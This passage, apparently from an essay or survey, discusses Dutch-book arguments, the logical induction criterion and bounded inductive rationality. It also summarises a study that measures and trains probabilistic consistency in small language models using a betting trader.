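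In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, David Christensen replies that the fault lies in the beliefs themselves. It is irrational to believe P while disbelieving "P or Q", and Christensen suggests that being more confident of P than of "P or Q" is irrational in much the same way. Credences imply which prices would be fair, even for someone who never bets. Brian Skyrms similarly treated the cunning bookmaker as a dramatic device. The person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain values a pair of shares, one on each outcome, at $1.20 when the pair is plainly worth $1, and the bets only make this inconsistency easier to see.

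This reply suits the classical argument, in which the bookmaker's wealth and speed don't matter. Both are part of the definition of logical induction, so it is less obvious there that the traders are only a device.

Some exploitation does reveal an inconsistent evaluation. If a reasoner prices A at 40 cents and "not not A" at 50 cents forever, she values the same thing in two ways, and a trader can exploit this by buying A and selling "not not A". But pricing them differently for a single day is just as inconsistent, and the criterion permits that. A price that swings between 40 and 60 cents forever can also be exploited, yet it need not involve any inconsistency at a given time. The reasoner keeps changing her mind, and two people who held those two opinions could lose money to the same trader without either being irrational.

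The limit on risk is easier to defend. Suppose a coin is fair and shares in heads are correctly priced at 50 cents. A gambler stakes $1 on heads, doubles her stake after every loss, and returns to $1 after every win. Each win leaves her $1 further ahead, so her gains can grow without limit even though the prices are correct, but a long run of tails could cost her any amount. If traders could take such risks, beating the market would not be evidence that its prices were wrong.

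Resisting exploitation does make beliefs rational if the traders trying to exploit them can lose only a limited amount. Against fair odds, a gambler who can never lose more than $1 has less than one chance in a thousand of ever being $1,000 ahead. If she gets that far, her winnings are evidence that the odds were wrong. Her wealth serves as the score in a statistical test, so even someone who doesn't care about money could accept the result. But this defence covers only traders who get rich in the actual world, and the logical induction criterion also counts winnings in other plausible worlds.

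The limit on running time is harder to justify. It applies to the traders, and a logical inductor may compute for far longer than any of them, so it could have had ample time to notice errors that none of the permitted traders can find. Polynomial time therefore doesn't measure what the reasoner herself could have noticed. This means the limit can't be defended by saying that a reasoner is to blame only for inconsistencies she had time to notice, although that claim would fit Pettigrew's idea of a limited point of view. Christensen's reply also gives no reason to draw the line at polynomial time.

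### From beliefs to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions. Standard theories of choice assume that an agent can work out everything relevant to her decision. This assumption leads to contradictions when her environment contains a description of her, as in games where the other players predict what she will do.

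Their theory replaces traders with hypotheses, which recommend choices and promise rewards. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promises of high rewards hold up. Suppose she can take $1 each day or open a box whose contents depend on a remote digit of π. A hypothesis might identify days on which the box will hold $5 on average. If its promises hold up whenever she tries it, she must not keep taking the $1 forever.

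The agent must test choices repeatedly because she learns nothing about the reward of a choice she doesn't take, whereas the deductive process outputs theorems whatever the prices are. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version of the folk theorem for the strategies such agents can settle on. Folk theorems are results about which outcomes players can sustain in repeated games. Their theory extends the inductive standard from beliefs to actions, but like logical induction, it evaluates an agent's behaviour over an infinite future.

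### Dutch books against language models

Dragonevskiy (2026) applies the idea to finite systems that already exist. He proposes that a language model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no bundle of bets on at most k related statements guarantees a profit above ε per dollar of shares, valued at full payout. The definition limits the size of the bettor's bundle but not the bettor's running time, and a single guaranteed profit above ε is enough to show a fault. This standard is closer to de Finetti's requirement than to the logical induction criterion.

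He measured four small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, by reading off the probabilities of their first answer words. He had decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median guaranteed profit was below 5 cents in every model. All four medians were below that, between 0 and 2.4 cents. Looking at the results afterwards, he found larger errors when the same question appeared in two formats, Russian yes-or-no and English true-or-false. Betting one format against the other earned an average of 15 cents in the smallest model and 6 cents in the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its median error was above 40 cents on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers.

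Dragonevskiy attributes the differences between formats to the way language models learn. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and a formal style makes the first author 70% likely while a casual style makes the second 70% likely. A perfect imitator gives the claim 70% in a formal context and 30% in a casual one. A trader can sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents in the formal context, buy the same bet for 30 cents in the casual one, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. The imitator predicts the text correctly, because style is evidence of who is writing. Its answers are faulty only when users treat them as opinions about the claim. Dragonevskiy's measurements fit this explanation but do not test it, because he found the pattern after making them.

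He then trained the smallest model against a trader that always found the best available bets. In two of the first four runs, the model became consistent but less accurate. In some failed runs, it assigned everything a probability of about 50%, and in others it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts. A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts, and a later one tested that penalty without the trader. The table gives the remaining guaranteed profits in cents.

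| Training | Betting on a statement and its negation (median) | Betting across formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 |
| Facts only | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and trader | 0.15 | 4.1 |

Accuracy on new facts was 85% with the trader and 83% with facts only, so consistency did not measurably reduce accuracy. Only the trader reduced the differences between formats. The results were similar in a model from another family, but the 7-billion-parameter model failed three of the preset tests after training, narrowly missing the target for consistency across formats and also falling short on accuracy and stability. The study has had no outside peer review, and Dragonevskiy kept the advance criteria in his own files instead of filing them with a registry.

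Dragonevskiy's last check casts doubt on the larger models' low scores before training. The 7-billion-parameter model gave answers close to 0% or 100% almost everywhere, even about fictional objects it had no evidence about. A model that is certain of everything can easily be consistent, and a measure of guaranteed profit cannot distinguish this from well-founded confidence. He concedes the general point with the example of a consistent flat-earther, whom no purely logical bet can beat. In logical induction, traders would bet on the pattern of the flat-earther's mistakes as the answers came in, but Dragonevskiy's bettors look only for sure gains.
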